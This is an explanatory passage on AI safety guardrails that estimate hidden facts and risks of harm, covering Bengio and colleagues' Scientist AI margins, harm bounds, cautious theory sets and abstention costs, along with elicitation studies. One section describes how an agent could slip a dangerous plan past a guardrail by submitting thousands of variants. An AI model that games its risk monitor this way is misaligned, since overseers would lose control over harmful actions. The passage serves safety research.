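All these grades have a selection problem, because they cover only the hidden facts that people can check, and those may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 claims are widely believed. Public records settle 200 of them, and 95% of these are true, partly because the records have corrected earlier mistakes. The other 800 are about private matters that nobody can look up, and only 70% of them are true. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

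| System | 200 checkable claims | 800 other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every widely believed claim 95% | 0.0475 | 0.2725 |
| Gives checkable claims 95% and the others 70% | 0.0475 | 0.21 |
| Always answers 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first system follows the consensus everywhere. On the checkable claims, it is perfectly calibrated and scores exactly as well as the second system. On the rest, it does worse than a system that always answers 50%, and grading against the public records would not reveal this. If the consensus is consistent, the system will also pass coherence checks, and peer prediction may reward it. Checking whether it is hiding a better estimate won't help either, because it doesn't have one.

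A developer who checks 200 of 1,000 claims and finds 190 true and 10 false knows only that the share of true claims among all 1,000 is between 19% and 99%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the other 800, usually that they resemble the 200 that were checked.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much this assumption matters for methods that elicit answers from language models. They argued that the usual test datasets are too convenient because truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these conveniences, and no method performed reliably well on them.

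Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When tested on whether politicians' and other public statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

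Another of their tests resembles a guardrail's task, in which almost every example is harmless. The methods had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random malicious command above a random safe one, so guessing gives 50%. Only one method exceeded 75%. It had learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 87% with a model of 70 billion parameters but 67% with one of eight billion. How well training on easy, checkable statements carried over therefore depended on the model, and the researchers could find this out only because they had labels for the commands. Canavan and colleagues warn that where such labels don't exist, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

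Developers can reduce the problem by choosing which claims to check before they know which are easy. In the example with 1,000 claims, they could draw 100 of the 800 private ones at random and pay investigators to pursue each as far as possible. If the investigators settle 90 and find that 63 are true, then between 63% and 73% of the sample is true, depending on the other ten. This is far enough below 95% to expose the first system, even allowing for sampling error.

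Facts that come out under a fixed rule are more useful for grading than facts that someone chose to reveal. If an archive opens all its files after 30 years, they are a fairer sample of its contents than the files a government chooses to release early. Even so, people may never have written down the most sensitive matters.

Neither approach works well for an AI system's intentions, because investigators may be unable to determine what the system intended in even one case. Researchers can plant an intention in a model and test whether a guardrail detects it, but this covers only the intentions they have thought of.

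## Deciding how far to rely on an answer about something hidden

Suppose people have set a guardrail to allow an action only if its posterior probability of harm is below 1%, and the system outputs 0.4%. The limit applies to the posterior itself, but 0.4% is a network's approximation of it, so someone has to decide how large an error to allow for.

### A margin for approximation error

Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for error when relying on the system's answer. Suppose the answer is within δ of the posterior with probability above 1 − β. The guardrail concludes that the posterior lies between l and h only if the answer lies between l + δ and h − δ, so the conclusion can be wrong only if the error exceeds δ.

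Checking a harm limit requires only the upper end of the interval, because a probability can't be below zero. The guardrail can therefore allow the action if the answer plus δ is below 1%. If the answer is 0.4%, a δ of 0.5% gives a sum of 0.9% and the action goes ahead, while a δ of 0.7% gives 1.1% and the guardrail blocks it. If δ is 1% or more, the guardrail blocks the action even when the answer is 0%.

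The evidence and the answer are the same each time, so how far to rely on the answer depends on δ. The 2026 paper gives no procedure for measuring δ, which Bengio and colleagues expect to shrink as computing power grows. They leave measuring the error to future work, but suggest building a separate estimator of the error in the system's risk estimates so that the guardrail could adjust its threshold. Tests on simulated truth and exact answers could provide an estimate of δ, at least for questions similar to the test cases.

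In his earlier blog post on safety bounds, Bengio divided the errors into three kinds. The network may give slightly wrong probabilities to the right hypotheses, give too much probability to an implausible one, or miss a plausible one. He thought developers could estimate the first kind from training errors and allow a margin for it. The second kind mostly makes the system too cautious. The third is the dangerous one, and the system's own samples don't reveal it.

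For example, suppose the hypotheses a system considers together have 97% of the posterior probability and give an average risk of 0.4%, while a hypothesis it has missed has the other 3% and puts the risk at 50%. The posterior risk is then about 1.9%, but the system answers 0.4%. A developer who checked only the hypotheses the system considers could find no error and set δ far too low.

Bengio's main remedy, besides exploring more widely, is to make sure the system considers every theory that people have written down, so that it misses only hypotheses that people have missed too. He also suggests using more computation on difficult questions. If a longer search moved the answer from 0.4% to 1%, at least one of the two answers would be 0.3 percentage points or more from the posterior. If the answer stayed at 0.4%, that would be some evidence that it is accurate but not proof, since both searches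 may have missed the same hypothesis.

Even if δ is correct, the system's error can exceed δ in up to a fraction β of cases. Suppose a guardrail judges a million actions, β is 0.1%, and 900 of the actions have a posterior risk above 1%. The system could misjudge all 900 and still be within δ on more than 99.9% of the million. When dangerous actions are rare, developers therefore need an error rate for those actions, because an average over all actions can hide the failures.

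### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution relative to a level ρ. A failure at that level is either of two cases:

- The system answers below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ.
- The system answers above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ.

At a level of 1%, an answer of 0.4% is a failure if the posterior is 1.2%. A system is epistemically cautious if, at every level, the share of questions it fails in use approaches zero as training continues.

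Proposition 4.14 in the 2026 paper is meant to show that the Scientist AI has this property. The proof first shows that in any failure, the answer is more than ρ/2 from the posterior. It then uses Assumption 4.13, which states that the share of questions with an error above some shrinking bound approaches zero. Once that bound is below ρ/2, those questions include every failure, so the share of failures approaches zero too.

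The proof is correct, but the proposition follows directly from the assumption that the system converges to the posterior. The proof gives developers no new reason to believe that a particular network has converged, and it doesn't establish how much training would make failures rare enough. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the system may still be overconfident on rare questions. They compare this to a well-established theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions.

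The definition also leaves out some errors that matter to a guardrail. A low answer counts as a failure only if the posterior is more than twice as high, so an answer of 0.6% is not a failure at any level when the posterior is 1.1%. But a guardrail that compared 0.6% directly with the 1% limit would wrongly allow the action.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the system as a whole. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)].) The theorem states that

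probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single misunderstanding of "harmful" could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. Bengio and colleagues reply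 that a misunderstanding systematic enough to cause the harm must be rare, but that is one of the things someone would have to show.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Developers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but finding none would prove much less. If they examined 10,000 randomly chosen predictors at that level and found none dangerous, the true share could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000, and with C at 1,000 the bound would be 30%. Dangerous predictors are also difficult to recognise, because their definition uses the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept that certification would need structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling.

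A small bound wouldn't show that the answer of 0.4% is reliable either, because the theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The theorem also doesn't establish that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, since individually acceptable risks can add up. A hundred independent actions with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Bengio and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to divide a total risk budget among the actions. To keep the total below 1%, each of the hundred actions would need a limit of about 0.01%, and δ would have to be even smaller.

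### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the risk under the true theory of the world, which the posterior average can understate. They imagine a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' risk estimates may hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the one from the correct theory.

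Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for choosing which ones to consider. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its share of the running total is at least α. The table gives an example with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of harm under the theory | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Second | 20% | 0.5% | 22% |
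| Third | 9% | 4% | 9.1% |
| Fourth | 1% | 30% | 1% |

The posterior average is 0.83%, so using it would allow the action under a 1% limit. With α at 15%, the guardrail keeps two theories and also allows the action, because the higher of their risks is 0.5%. With α at 5%, it adds the third theory, whose 4% risk makes it block the action. With α at 0.4%, it keeps all four and estimates the risk at 30%.

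The guarantee holds if α is less than ε times the prior of the true theory, where ε is the chance of failure that people accept. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true theory stays in the set however long the system runs, and the real risk never exceeds the highest risk in the set. This works because data produced by the true theory rarely push its posterior far below its prior. For example, the probability that the posterior ever falls below 5% of the prior is at most 5%.

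The proof assumes that the theories can be put in a list, that the true one is on the list and has a positive prior, that every theory assigns a probability to harm, and that the posterior is exact. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version in which, after enough observations, the guardrail can use only the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, which is the third in the table. They don't establish how many observations are enough.

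Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows the prior of the true theory. If that prior were 10%, keeping the chance of failure to 5% would require α below 0.5%. Under a prior based on description length, a true theory 100 bits long would require α below about 4 × 10^(−32) for the same chance of failure. The set could then include very far-fetched theories, and some of them would probably predict harm from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

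### The exploding bandit

An experiment tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds. Each action had ten yes/no features, and a hidden list of ten yes/no values determined which features raised the average reward. If a reward went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. There were only 1,024 possible lists, few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

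Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Values in between performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since each list had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem's guarantee applies only for α below about 0.001.

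The estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. A developer who looked only at how often the bound held would have missed this.

### Where the guarantee ends

An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls the harm bound a genuine result but argues that it depends on the true theory being among the hypotheses, which nobody can check independently. If the true theory is missing, no weaker guarantee applies. Verifying that it is included would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

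This criticism is largely right. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how, with independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth even if none is exactly true. But a theory can be closest overall and still be wrong about a rare harm.

The posterior may never settle. Their example has a fair coin and two theories with equal priors, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same amount. If the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, ten more heads than tails raise the first theory's posterior to 98%. After 100 tosses, the chance that one side leads by at least ten is more than one in three. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other. If an action were dangerous under only one of them, a guardrail using the posterior average would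 keep changing its decision for no good reason.

A guarantee that depends on an untestable condition still has some use. Poor predictions of observables can show that the condition has probably failed, although good ones can't prove that it holds. The critique presents the mathematical gap as work to be done, not as a refutation.

Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem that good predictions would not reveal. The harm variable might be 1 when harm occurs under one theory, and 1 when someone records harm under another. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their prior odds don't change. If the recording process fails, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one for a guardrail. With a small enough α, the cautious set will probably contain both theories until the first failure. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to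 tamper with the records, if tampering is harm under the first theory.

The bound also needs an allowance for approximation error, which the 2024 paper leaves open. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose each variant of a dangerous plan has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly allowed by the guardrail. An agent that submits 5,000 variants has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. A value of δ measured on ordinary requests would not apply to requests that an agent has selected in this way.

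### The cost of abstaining

The Scientist AI design has its guardrail withhold an answer when it can't establish that releasing it is safe. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as raising it from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. An error of half a percentage point therefore matters much more when the risk is low. It can turn 0.1% into 0.6%, which multiplies the odds by about six.

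The rule assumes that withholding is the safer option. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. Doing nothing would be a poor default for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, because doctors might not be able to use either copy.

Abstention also blocks actions that would have been harmless. For example, the system might give the exact posterior risk for 10,000 proposed actions, although the developers don't know that its answers are exact. The risk is 0.1% for 9,000 of them, 0.4% for 800 and 0.7% for 200. With no margin, a guardrail with a 1% limit allows them all. With a margin δ of 0.5%, it blocks 200, and with δ at 0.7%, it blocks 1,000. The larger margin blocks 800 more actions, of which about 797 would have been harmless.

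Blocking those 800 actions is worthwhile only if one harm is at least 250 times as bad as blocking a harmless action. A limit of 1% implies a ratio of about 100, so by the operators' own standard the extra blocking is a net loss. They block them anyway because they can't tell that the answers are exact. If they lower δ without better evidence, they accept more risk. Measuring δ more accurately would let them allow more harmless actions without adding risk.

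### Evidence that should lower reliance

A margin of δ protects only against poor approximation, not against a wrong prior, model or meaning. Each kind of error has its own warning signs, and any of these signs is a reason to rely less on the answer.

| Kind of error | Evidence that should lower reliance |
|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Another reasonable prior moves the answer across the limit, and there are few comparable cases that could show which prior is better. |
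| Wrong model | The system predicts related observables badly, or its posterior keeps swinging between theories as data arrive. |
| Poor approximation | The system makes errors larger than δ on exact or simulated cases, contradicts itself, or changes its answer after a longer search or when someone suggests a new hypothesis. |
| Wrong meaning | The answer changes with a paraphrase, or follows the records or the consensus in cases where investigators know these to be wrong. |
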